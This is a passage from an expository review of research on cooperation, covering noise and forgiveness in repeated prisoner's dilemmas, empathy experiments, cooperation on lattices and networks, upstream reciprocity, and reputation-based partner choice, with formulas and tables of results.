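| **4** | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| **5** | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Both alternatives restore cooperation within two rounds, but each has a weakness. Pavlov cooperates every other round with somebody who always defects, because it switches moves after the poor result of mutual defection. Contrition works only if the player at fault knows it. If Bob misreads Ann's cooperation as defection, Ann has nothing to be contrite about and will think his retaliation is unprovoked. To restore cooperation, she would have to work out how her move looked to him. Radzvilavicius and colleagues build this kind of viewpoint-taking into observers who judge reputations.

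Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared the three remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. The generous version of tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but the contrite version did even better against players who had, because it restored mutual cooperation quickly.

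Other simulations also favour generosity. Rumble and colleagues describe a tournament that Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout ran with random errors, in which tit for tat came eighth out of 13. A strategy that retaliated only when the other player's cooperation fell below 80% of the maximum earned 17.05 points per period, compared with 15.00 for tit for tat and 8.99 for an unforgiving strategy. But in simulations by Peter Kollock, generous strategies lost their advantage when errors affected 80% or more of the moves, presumably because the moves then revealed very little about the players' intentions.

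### A generous partner in the laboratory

Simulation results depend on which strategies the programmers include, and real people might take advantage of a generous partner. Van Lange and colleagues therefore tested generosity on people. They recruited 205 participants in Amsterdam and analysed data from 184, after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions and one who became suspicious. In each of 53 rounds, a participant and a partner had ten coins apiece and decided how many to give to the other. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a whole guilder to the other player. The money was hypothetical, but participants believed that higher earnings would improve their chances of winning a book token.

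The partner was in fact a computer program. It gave six coins in the first round, and after that it either gave exactly what the participant had last given (tit for tat) or one coin more ("tit for tat plus 1"). In three of the four noise conditions, the computer took two coins off somebody's intended gift in eight of the 53 rounds. Participants knew that this could happen, but only the player whose gift had shrunk learned when it did. The table gives the average number of coins that participants meant to give:

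| Gifts affected by noise | Strict partner | Generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| **Both players'** | 5.15 | 6.81 |
| **Participant's only** | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| **Partner's only** | 4.60 | 6.30 |

Noise reduced participants' cooperation with a strict partner by about a third but had no significant effect on their cooperation with a generous one. Without noise, generosity brought no benefit. Participants gave the generous partner slightly less than the strict one, though the difference was not significant.

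The participants can't have been strict reciprocators. If two strict players had started at six coins and noise had affected each in turn, they would have been giving nothing by round 36, since every incident removes two coins for good and tit for tat never adds any. The participants in that condition still gave the strict partner 5.15 coins on average. People evidently forgive somewhat without prompting, but not enough to cancel the effect of noise.

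Van Lange and colleagues think noise reduces cooperation by making the partner seem unkind. Participants rated the strict partner's kindness and generosity at 5.04 without noise and between 3.76 and 4.36 with it, while ratings of the generous partner hardly changed. But participants gave these ratings after the game, so a poor opinion of the partner may have been a result of low cooperation as well as a cause.

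The generous partner earned about the same as the strict one, averaging 7.97 guilders a round across all conditions compared with 7.86. Together, the two players earned 1.19 guilders more when the partner was generous, and almost all of that gain went to the participant. Still, the generous partner was in little danger of exploitation. Each of the first nine coins a participant gave cost half a guilder and brought back a whole guilder in the next round, so even a completely selfish participant should have given nine. The tenth coin brought nothing back, because the partner couldn't give more than ten.

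The experimenters assigned the partners, so the differences in the table must come from the partners' influence rather than from cooperative people choosing generous partners. The experiment therefore shows that one player's behaviour can raise or lower another's cooperation, at least within a pair.

Two other experiments support the result reasonably well. In an earlier one by the same team, which used four coins and included accidental gains as well as losses, noise also hurt cooperation only with a strict partner. But the generous partner did not get significantly more cooperation under noise than the strict one. Rumble and colleagues describe a later study by Anthon Klapwijk and Paul Van Lange, in which players took turns delivering each other's parcels in a virtual city where closed streets caused delays. Under noise, a generous partner again got more cooperation than a strict or a stingy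 one.

Explaining oneself can help too. In *How to cope with "noise" in social dilemmas* (2004), Tazelaar, Van Lange and Ouwerkerk found that communication about noise reduced its harmful effects, although in their second study it did so only for people with low trust.

### Empathy for someone who has defected

The generous partner in Amsterdam was programmed to be that way, but people need a reason to give more than they received. Emotional empathy is an obvious candidate.

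The psychologist Daniel Batson tested the effect of empathy in single-round games, where kindness can't win a player cooperation in later rounds. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, Batson and Moran (1999) had 60 undergraduate women play a prisoner's dilemma once and led some of them to feel empathy for the other player. Those women cooperated significantly more, whether the experimenters presented the game as a social exchange or as a business transaction. The other women cooperated less in the business version. Batson and Moran infer that empathy differs from a general sense of moral duty, which people seem to regard as less binding in business.

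Batson and Nadia Ahmad ran a harder follow-up test in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II* (2001). They told another 60 women, before they made their choice, that the other player had already defected. The women therefore knew what the other had done and could only lose money by cooperating. Among those whom the experimenters had not led to feel empathy, 5% cooperated anyway, much as one would expect from conditional cooperators facing someone who gives nothing. Among those who had been led to feel empathy, 45% cooperated.

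In the terms used above, empathy raised the probability of forgiving a defection from 0.05 to 0.45. If people forgave at that rate in a repeated game, exploiting them would earn less than cooperating with them if $b$ were more than about 1.8 times $c$. The comparison is rough because nobody in this experiment faced a second defection. The sample was also small, with 60 participants, so the percentages are based on the choices of a few dozen women.

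In such experiments, researchers commonly ask one group to imagine how the other person feels and another to stay objective. Pooled results suggest that asking people to stay objective lowers their empathic concern, while asking them to imagine the other person's feelings does not significantly raise it. Studies that rely on this contrast may therefore show what happens when people suppress their empathy rather than when they have more of it.

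### Empathy under noise

Ann Rumble, Paul Van Lange and Craig Parks combined the two lines of research in *The benefits of empathy* (2010). As in the Amsterdam experiment, participants played a repeated dilemma in which they chose how much to cooperate. Some were induced to feel empathy for the other player. Negative noise reduced cooperation among the rest but not among those who felt empathy. According to the 2022 review by Rumble and colleagues, empathy was less effective at motivating generosity when the other player was intentionally uncooperative.

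None of these experiments directly compared empathy with generosity, so we don't know from them whether empathy does more. The Amsterdam program removed the effect of noise without feeling anything, so generous behaviour is sufficient, whatever the motive. Empathy could add something if it made people readier to attribute a disappointing move to bad luck. Rumble and colleagues suggest this, but they note that the evidence on how such explanations affect cooperation is mostly indirect. The more secure conclusion is that empathy gives people a motive to be generous when they would otherwise retaliate.

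That motive is harder to keep within safe limits than a fixed rate of forgiveness. The weaker effect on intentional offenders in the repeated game suggests that empathy gives some protection against exploitation, but the 45% who cooperated with a known defector suggest that the protection is limited. These results may differ because people overlook a single defection from someone they feel sorry for but lose patience if it continues. Even without induced empathy, many people are slow to retaliate. Rumble and colleagues describe an experiment in which only eight of 64 people took away some of an uncooperative partner's money, even though they could do so at no cost to themselves.

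In groups, empathy can do harm even when no one tries to exploit it. Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, warn that it can threaten the collective good, in some circumstances more than self-interest does. Empathy is concern for a particular person, and what someone gives to that person is no longer available to the group. Van Lange and colleagues cite simulations in which plain generosity also became less valuable as groups grew, and selfishness was the better strategy in groups of more than seven or eight. Both remedies therefore seem best suited to pairs.

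There is also less evidence that empathy protects cooperation from noise than that generosity does. The 2022 review cites only the 2010 experiment to support the claim about empathy, and Rumble was an author of both. Results on empathy and cooperation more generally are mixed. In four public goods experiments where players differed in status, empathy increased cooperation only very slightly overall, and status and money mattered more. Those games did not involve noise, so they don't contradict the 2010 result, but they suggest that the large effect in Batson and Ahmad's one-shot game may not carry over to other settings.

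Players in the repeated experiments also could not leave their partners. Outside the laboratory, someone with a disappointing partner can forgive, retaliate or find a new one. Rumble and colleagues expect people to forgive more readily in societies where new partners are hard to find, though this is still a conjecture. If it is right, cooperating pairs in those societies would last because partners forgave each other's lapses, whereas pairs in societies where it is easy to leave would last because people who had been let down went to other partners.

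## Models of cooperation spreading by imitation and by passing help on

Neighbours who can't leave each other may still come to behave alike. When researchers say that cooperation "spreads" between them, they can mean any of three processes:

| Process | What an agent responds to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying success** | Its neighbours' payoffs | Adopts the behaviour of those who earn more |
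| **Matching** | Its neighbours' actions | Cooperates if enough of them cooperate |
| **Paying forward** | How others have treated it | Helps a third party after receiving help |

Most evolutionary models use copying.

### Clusters on a lattice

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a square grid. The players had no memory and used one of two strategies, always cooperating or always defecting. In every round they played against their neighbours, and then all simultaneously copied the strategy of their highest-earning neighbour unless they had earned more themselves. Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, works through a version in which each player has eight neighbours, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns $T>1$ from a cooperator, and every other payoff is practically zero.

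A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears after one round, but a three-by-three block of cooperators can survive and grow. The cooperator in the middle of each side has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector facing it touches three cooperators and earns $3T$. If $T<5/3$, that defector switches to cooperation and the block grows. If $T$ is between $5/3$ and $8/3$, the block keeps its size, because the cooperator in the centre earns 8 and the other cooperators copy it.

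A defector at the corner of a large block of defectors touches five cooperators, so defectors can also spread if $5T>8$, or $T>8/5$. Between $8/5$ and $5/3$, cooperators therefore advance along straight edges and defectors advance at corners. The pattern never settles, but from most starting points the share of cooperators stays close to 30%. Cooperators dominate below this range and defectors dominate above it. In a well-mixed population, cooperators would die out at any $T$ above 1.

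The result doesn't depend on all players updating at the same moment. Nowak shows a block of nine cooperators invading a population of defectors at $T=1.59$ when players update one at a time in random order. However, randomness makes the boundaries irregular, which favours defectors.

### When copying favours cooperation on a network

The thresholds above apply to one grid. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) looked for a condition that would hold on networks in general. In their model, each of $N$ individuals has $k$ neighbours. A cooperator loses $c$ for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains $b$, so a cooperator with $i$ cooperating neighbours has a net gain of $bi-ck$.

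At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their own type. Their chances are proportional to fitness, which is $1-w+w\times\text{payoff}$. This is called death–birth updating. In cultural terms, a random person gives up their old behaviour and takes up a neighbour's, with some preference for neighbours who are doing well. The calculation assumes that $w$ is small, so payoffs have only a slight effect ("weak selection"), and that the population is much larger than $k$. Selection then favours cooperation if

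$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

"Favours" here means that, when the condition holds, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population is above $1/N$ and a single defector's is below it. Either would have a $1/N$ chance if payoffs made no difference.

To see why, consider a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Each has $k-1$ other neighbours. Because behaviour passes between neighbours, cooperators tend to have more cooperators around them, and under weak selection the difference averages exactly one. The cooperator therefore receives $b$ more than the defector and pays $ck$ more. With four neighbours and $c=1$, let $m$ be the average number of cooperators among the defector's other neighbours:

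| Average payoff | $b=3$ | $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | $3(m+1)-4=3m-1$ | $5(m+1)-4=5m+1$ |
| **Defector** | $3m$ | $5m$ |
| **Cooperator's advantage** | $-1$ | $+1$ |

The advantage at $b=5$ is tiny. Ohtsuki and colleagues set $w=0.01$ in their simulations, so one extra unit of payoff raises the cooperator's chance of winning the place from 50% to about 50.25%.

The condition is another case of $rb>c$, with $r=1/k$. Here the assortment comes entirely from local copying, since nobody chooses a neighbour.

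The condition for cooperation depends on how individuals update their behaviour. If the chosen individual may also keep its own behaviour, with a probability that depends on its own fitness, cooperation needs $b/c>k+2$, so with four neighbours a ratio of 5 is no longer enough. Under birth–death updating, where an individual reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because the competitors are now next to each other. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also gets help from the cooperator it competes with. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, but only the cooperator loses fitness by giving it.

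The same arithmetic applies to the pairwise comparison rule, in which the learner and the player it may copy are neighbours. Szabó and Tőke's cooperators survived under that rule, but selection in their model was strong and players also played against themselves. The rule $b/c>k$ therefore applies to one kind of copying when payoffs have little effect on who is copied, and not to networks in general.

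Within those limits the condition works well. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals and between 2 and 10 neighbours on average, it was necessary but not quite sufficient, and it fitted the larger populations better. It fitted slightly less well on networks where some individuals have many more neighbours than others. Ohtsuki and colleagues also pointed out that people may have many acquaintances but few strong ties, in which case the $k$ that matters could be small. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, made this idea precise with an "effective degree", a measure of the number of neighbours that accounts for some ties carrying more weight than others. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) derives approximate thresholds for any weighted network, and *Social comparison shapes the evolution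 of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) derives one for individuals who judge their success against that of others.

### Matching what neighbours do

An agent can copy its neighbours without any information about payoffs. In a simple contagion, each cooperating neighbour has an independent chance $p$ of getting the agent to cooperate, so the agent starts cooperating with probability $1-(1-p)^m$ when it has $m$ such neighbours. With $p=0.2$, this probability is 20% for one neighbour and 36% for two. In a threshold contagion, cooperating neighbours have no effect until there are enough of them.

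Simple contagion can spread cooperation along any tie, but threshold contagion needs overlapping neighbourhoods. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours on each side and people who start cooperating don't stop, a single cooperator eventually converts everyone if one cooperating neighbour is enough. If it takes two, a single cooperator converts nobody, but two side by side convert the next person along, who neighbours both, and then the next. If the same ties were scattered at random over a large population, the two cooperators would probably share no neighbour and cooperation would not spread.

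A threshold can arise because people don't want to lose money. A cooperator with $m$ cooperating neighbours earns $mb-ck$, which is at least zero if $m\ge ck/b$. With four neighbours, a cooperator needs one cooperating neighbour to avoid a loss if $b/c=5$, and two if $b/c=3$. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, point out that one cooperating neighbour is enough to earn more than zero exactly when $b/c>k$. The rule might therefore describe conditional cooperators who are content to earn more than zero, even though each would earn more by defecting.

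### Passing help on

Someone who has received help may help a third person out of gratitude, which is called upstream reciprocity. Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch showed in 2007 that upstream reciprocity doesn't lead to cooperation on its own, but can evolve and increase cooperation when linked to direct reciprocity or to a spatial structure in which cooperators cluster.

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, give a short calculation that shows the problem. Let a fraction $x$ of a well-mixed population be upstream reciprocators, let $h$ be the fraction of those who currently feel grateful and therefore help, and let everyone else defect. A grateful person helps whoever comes next, so defectors get as much help as reciprocators do. Without mutation, reciprocators therefore decline just as unconditional cooperators do, only slowed down by the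 factor $h$:

$$\dot{x} = -ch\,x(1-x).$$

Gratitude determines when someone helps but not whom, so it can't direct help towards those who give it.

Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, found that triangles and other short loops in a network do very little to support upstream reciprocity. Their effect matters because real social networks are full of triangles, and help might travel round a loop and come back to the person who started it. Masuda tested this by working out when nobody in a fully cooperative network would gain by defecting. Cooperation was also less likely in larger populations.

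Reputation can do more. Dubey and Chakraborty add discriminators, whom they call downstream reciprocators. Defectors get nothing from them, but upstream reciprocators sometimes do, because their acts of gratitude improve their image. If a fraction $g$ of the upstream reciprocators have a good image and a fraction $y$ of the population are downstream reciprocators, gratitude earns more than defection when

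$$b\,g\,y > ch.$$

With $b=1$, $c=0.1$, $h=0.7$ and $g=0.8$, this requires only about 9% of the population to be downstream reciprocators. Depending on the parameter values, either all three types then coexist stably or downstream reciprocators take over.

Dubey and Chakraborty also simulated finite populations on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Upstream reciprocity was most common when that number was intermediate, which they attribute to a trade-off between clustering with other cooperators and exposure to defectors. The outcome depended heavily on how the population renewed itself, including whether reputation and gratitude were reset each generation for everyone or only for newcomers. Helpers in these simulations gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained.

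Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games*, put both forms of reciprocity into one strategy. Players meet in random groups of $N$. An "integrated reciprocator" who received help in the previous round shares a benefit among everyone in the group, and otherwise shares it only among members with a good image. Let $z$ be the fraction of integrated reciprocators in a population whose other members all defect. The chance that an integrated reciprocator was helped in the previous round is $u=1-(1-z)^{N-1}$, and its advantage over a defector is

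$$u\,[(1-u)(b-c)-c].$$

If $b/c>2$, the population settles at a stable mixture in which

$$z = 1-\left(\frac{c}{b-c}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, integrated reciprocators make up 75% of the population when players meet in pairs, 50% in groups of three, 29% in groups of five and 14% in groups of ten.

Paying forward contributes nothing to this success, because it helps defectors as much as anyone. In the formula, it only reduces these players' advantage. If they rewarded good reputations and never paid forward, their advantage would be $u(b-c)$, which is always positive, and defectors would disappear. Sasaki and colleagues see a benefit in the survival of defectors, because defectors stop unconditional cooperators from spreading and undermining the system. But this protection depends on the strong assumption that anyone who behaves differently from an integrated reciprocator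 has a bad image, including people who help everybody.

If keeping track of gratitude and reputations has a small cost, other conditional strategies can't invade the mixture either, but integrated reciprocators can no longer spread from very small numbers. In groups of three with a cost of 0.2, they must start at about 4% of the population to spread, and they then settle at 43%. Both teams' results are consistent with Nowak and Roch's conclusion that paying forward can survive when another mechanism supports it.

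### Do people on fixed networks behave like this?

For years, keeping the same neighbours did not seem to make people cooperate more. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed an experiment with 400 people, some of whom kept their places on a lattice while others changed neighbours after every interaction. Cooperation was well below what the models predict, and it was no higher among those who kept their places.

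Rand and colleagues suspected that $b/c$ had been too low for the number of neighbours in such experiments. In the experiment just described, $b/c$ was 3 and each player had four neighbours. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used the equivalent of 2.67 with five neighbours, and Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, used the equivalent of 5.67 with eight. By the $b/c>k$ rule, cooperation should have failed in all three.

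Rand and colleagues tested the rule by arranging people on a ring. In each round, a player could pay $c=10$ points per neighbour to give every neighbour $b$ points, or do nothing. Players then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours and $b/c=6$. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round. The difference in the second half of the game was significant, but not by a wide margin ($p=0.039$).

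In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds, with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours ($k$) and a $b/c$ of 2, 4 or 6, in all nine combinations. Cooperation levelled off in the second half in the three combinations where $b/c$ exceeded $k$, and kept falling in the other six. It ended no higher when $b/c$ equalled $k$ than when $b/c$ was below $k$. A larger benefit alone doesn't explain the difference. Cooperation also declined in reshuffled groups with the same three combinations, and the difference in the final round was still significant after controlling for $b/c$, though only just ($p=0.047$).

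Cooperators clustered together only where $b/c$ exceeded $k$. The experimenters had assigned the positions and nobody could move, so the clusters must have formed because players influenced each other, not because they chose their partners.

The evidence that players copied their best-paid neighbours, as the theory assumes, is poor. The apparent imitation in the lattice data may have been plain defection. A 2014 comparison of lattice experiments, also led by Grujić, has the subtitle "Conditional cooperation and payoff irrelevance". In Rand and colleagues' data, defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about one time in six, which can't be imitation because none of their neighbours was cooperating. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time where $b/c$ was lower than the theory requires and 5.1% where it was high enough. Such spontaneous switches break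 up clusters and raise the required ratio. At a rate of 5.1%, the required ratio rises to 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, which the three successful combinations still met.

Matching could produce the same threshold even if players don't copy success. Suppose each player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. If I cooperate, I raise the probability that each of my $k$ neighbours cooperates in the next round by $1/k$. On average, I gain one more cooperating neighbour, which is worth $b$ to me, at a cost of $ck$. Ignoring later rounds, I benefit from cooperating if $b/c>k$. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the condition than for the evolutionary model behind it.

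Ordinary reciprocity between fixed neighbours may also have contributed. Rand and colleagues reply that earlier experiments with fixed neighbours did not produce stable cooperation, but most of those experiments had lower benefits or more neighbours, which should also make reciprocity harder.

Two earlier experiments met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues note that one ran each of its two networks only once, and that the other didn't tell players how the payoffs worked, which probably made them experiment more. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody had proposed them before the results were in.

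The rings also gave everyone the same number of neighbours. In networks where some people have many more neighbours than others, it may matter who has the most. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Offers became fairer when the people with the strongest preference for fairness were in the best-connected positions.

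## Choosing partners by reputation

On a fixed network, someone whose neighbour defects can only tolerate it or defect in return. When the network isn't fixed, people can often leave, and reputations help them decide whom to leave and whom to approach. Researchers use the term partner choice for agents' decisions to form, keep or cut ties.

### Why leaving differs from refusing

Suppose again that everyone agrees Bob is bad. Under image scoring, Ann loses her good reputation if she refuses to help him. If she can choose whom to help, she can pass over Bob and help Carl instead. This punishes Bob, who gets nothing, but Ann keeps her good reputation because her record shows that she helped. Since she didn't refuse anyone, observers don't have to work out whether a refusal was justified.

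In lasting relationships, leaving can make defection unprofitable even without a public record. Suppose people meet new partners at random, all at the same rate, and play the donation game with each partner every round until one of them leaves. Let a fraction $x$ of the population cooperate. Ties between two cooperators last $T_{CC}$ rounds on average, and ties between a cooperator and a defector last $T_{CD}$. A new tie then earns a cooperator $x(b-c)T_{CC}-(1-x)cT_{CD}$ on average and a defector $xbT_{CD}$, so cooperators do better if

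$$\frac{T_{CC}}{T_{CD}} > 1+\frac{c}{x(b-c)}.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, cooperators' ties to each other must last 1.5 times as long as their ties to defectors when half the population cooperates, and 3.5 times as long when a tenth does.

This calculation assumes that defectors can't speed up their search when they lose partners. If they can replace a lost partner at once, leaving them does little to reduce their payoff. Among people who nearly all cooperate, a defector would then get $b$ from a new partner every round, while cooperators earn $b-c$. Reputation lowers the defector's payoff. If prospective partners know the defector's record with probability $q$ and refuse when they do, the defector earns $b(1-q)$ per round. Cooperators then earn more if $q>c/b$, which is the same as Nowak and Sigmund's condition.

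### Markets for partners

In 1994, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein compared partner choice to a market. In these "biological markets", supply and demand determine how partner choice affects cooperation. Someone who offers little can keep a partner who has no alternative, but will lose one who has better offers.

In 1998 Gilbert Roberts introduced the related idea of competitive altruism. When people choose their partners, someone who wants to be chosen may need to be more generous than the other candidates. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer reported in 2007 that people did compete in this way when others could choose them as partners. Sylwester and Roberts (2010), in *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*, found that a cooperative reputation can benefit people by making them more likely to be chosen for profitable partnerships. The reward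 for a good reputation is then access to a good partner, rather than a gift as in indirect reciprocity. Sylwester and Roberts later compared the two mechanisms in *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity*.

Early models of reciprocity didn't let players leave their partners, which helps to explain why strategies such as tit for tat did so well in them. A player who can't leave a bad partner has to punish them by defecting. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners* (2022) argues that selection favours different strategies depending on how easy it is to switch partners, and reports that people's motivations vary accordingly.

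### Dropping the partner with the lowest reputation

The models of copying in the previous section held the network fixed. Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, let the network and the strategies change together. Individuals are linked to a limited number of partners and face a temptation to defect against them. From time to time an individual does one of two things:

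- **Imitate.** It changes its strategy by copying one of its partners.
- **Switch.** It drops the partner with the lowest reputation and replaces it, either with the most reputable of its partners' partners or with someone picked at random from the whole population.

An individual's reputation reflects its past behaviour, and Fu and colleagues also examined what happens when older behaviour counts for less. A simple score of this kind is

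$$R_t = \delta R_{t-1} + a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the individual cooperated in round $t$ and 0 if it defected. With $\delta=1$ the score counts every cooperative act ever performed. With $\delta=0.5$ a steady cooperator has a score of 2, a single defection cuts it to 1, and three more rounds of cooperation bring it back to 1.88.

The outcome depends on how fast people change partners compared with how fast they change strategies. If there are $W$ partner switches for every imitation, the next event is an imitation with probability $1/(1+W)$. At $W=0$ the network never changes. At $W=4$ people switch partners in 80% of events, so a cooperator can often leave a defector before copying it.

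Fu and colleagues found that cooperation can prevail, but individuals must switch partners more often when the temptation to defect is larger or the network is denser. The effect of density makes sense, since one switch replaces a quarter of somebody's partners if they have four but only a tenth if they have ten. Cooperation also did better when individuals more often chose new partners from among their partners' partners instead of strangers. When they switched without regard to reputation, cooperation was much less successful.

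The same process makes some individuals far better connected than others. In a similar model, Du and Fu (2011, *Partner Selection Shapes the Strategic and Topological Evolution of Cooperation*) found that a few successful individuals attracted many partners and became hubs, whose behaviour then directly influenced the less connected individuals around them. Cooperators in this model end up together both because people choose the hubs for their reputations and because they then copy them, two causes that this field tries to separate.

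Being able to move does not have the same effect on cooperation as being able to choose partners. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with empty sites that they could move to. Players could leave a bad neighbour but couldn't stop one from following them. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating the defectors next to them.

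Modellers have also studied games in which players may opt out. Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) add reputation to such games in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*.

### How choice rescues image scoring

In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) tested whether image scoring can sustain cooperation when donors choose their recipients.

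In the model, each player starts with a score of 0. After that, the score depends only on the player's last move, and is 1 if the player helped and −1 if the player refused. A player's strategy is to help everyone, help anyone who has not just refused, help only those who have just helped, or help nobody. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, which makes cooperation harder than in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where the recipient gained ten times what the donor lost. Players belong to groups of 100, and each meets every other member about once, as donor or recipient.

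With random pairing, a donor gets one recipient and decides whether to help. With partner choice, the donor can reject recipients until it finds one with a positive score. If it goes through roughly the whole group without finding one, it must accept the last recipient. The table shows the average share of cooperative moves over 10,000 generations. In the last three rows, partner choice was itself a trait that could spread or die out.

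| Simulation | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Image scores, random recipients** | 52% |
| **Image scores, chosen recipients** | 96% |
| **Standing, random recipients** | 85% |
| **Standing, chosen recipients** | 96% |
| **Image scores, chosen recipients, groups of 10** | 95% |
| **Image scores, chosen recipients, groups of 4** | 71% |
| **Choosing optional and free** | 88% |
| **Choosing optional, 50% risk of losing the turn per rejection** | 80% |
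| **Choosing optional, 90% risk of losing the turn per rejection** | 72% |

Cooperation rose and fell in cycles when recipients were random, but stayed close to the maximum when donors chose them. With partner choice, it reached the same level even when everyone started as a defector, so partner choice can explain how cooperation begins as well as how it persists. Once donors could choose, standing, which requires observers to know whom a donor refused, had almost no advantage over plain image scores. This may help explain why many people in laboratory experiments seemed content to judge others by their actions alone.

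Roberts attributes the result to better discrimination by donors. The average score of those who received help rose from −0.13 to 0.92 when donors could choose. Part of that rise must be because nearly everyone had a good score by then. But those whom donors refused had an average score of −0.93, so donors were clearly telling good scores from bad.

When choosing was optional, only about half the population did it, probably because donors in this model get nothing back from their recipients. An unconditional helper earns a good score whoever it helps, so it gains nothing itself by choosing, even though its choosing would protect the group. In a real partnership, where both sides contribute, choosing well should benefit the chooser directly. Computer programs that learn by trial and error can also come to select cooperative partners.

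Partner choice can support cooperation in groups too. *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci, 2014) models players who contribute to a common pool if the average image score of the other members of their group is high enough. Each group has a core of members and fills its remaining places from outside. When groups of 20 filled five places with outsiders who had positive scores, everyone was cooperating after about ten generations. Filling those places at random led to less cooperation than in a population without this group structure.

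The payoffs made this an easy test, though. In a group of 20, each contribution was multiplied by 17, so a player who gave 1 unit got 0.85 back and lost only 0.15, while the other members gained 16.15 between them. Even a small advantage from being admitted to more groups can outweigh that loss.

### Letting people change partners

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared four kinds of network in an online experiment. The experimenters shuffled the ties in the first network at random every round and kept those in the second fixed. Players could make and break ties in the other two, rarely in one and often in the other. A cooperative act benefited all of a player's partners equally, so players could reward or punish a particular partner only by changing their ties.

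Cooperation declined over time in the shuffled networks, the fixed networks, and those where players could rarely change their ties. It stayed high only where players could change ties often. They tended to break ties with defectors and form ties with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

These results seemed to support the idea that cooperation requires a minimum rate of rewiring (changing ties). But the experimenters offered players only randomly chosen partners, and nobody could refuse a link that someone else had proposed. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) removed both restrictions in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*.

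People recruited online played in groups of 24. Each game had 12 rounds, and each player started with five partners. Depending on the game, players could change partners after every round, every third round or every sixth round, making up to one, three or five changes each time. A change was either dropping a partner or proposing a link to any other player, and only new links needed the other player's consent. Players could see what everyone in the group had done in the previous five rounds.

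When players could change partners after every round or every third round, cooperation started higher than on fixed networks and stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. Even a single change every three rounds had a significant effect, although that rate was well below the one that had failed in the 2011 experiment. Each additional opportunity to change partners helped less than the one before. Wang and colleagues found no sign of a threshold.

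Cooperators generally did not punish defectors by cutting links with them, and only 10% of changes were deletions. They accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed, even though they lost a point per round on each one. Cooperators were still linked to each other more often than expected by chance, mainly because they avoided forming new links with defectors and because defectors seldom proposed links to them.

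Wang and colleagues suspected that the payoffs were responsible, so they changed two of them:

| Points per round from one tie | Original game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 4 | 4 |
| **Cooperating with a defector** | −1 | −5 |
| **Defecting against a cooperator** | 7 | 7 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | −1 |
| **No tie** | 0 | 0 |

In the original game, a cooperator who could add or drop one partner gained 4 points by adding a cooperator but only 1 by dropping a defector. (The donation game with $b=5$ and $c=1$ gives the same two numbers.) In the modified game, dropping a defector saved 5 points.

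However, limited opportunities can't be the whole explanation. In some of the original games, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round, so players had hardly anybody left to add. Cooperators who then met defection still started defecting instead of leaving. The payoffs in the bottom two rows of the table may explain why. In the original game, a player facing a defector earned 1 point a round by retaliating and nothing by leaving. In the modified game, the player lost a point by retaliating and nothing by leaving.

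With the modified payoffs, the share of deletions rose to 22%. In seven of nine games where players could change partners, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. This is striking because the larger loss from being exploited could just as well have made players more cautious.

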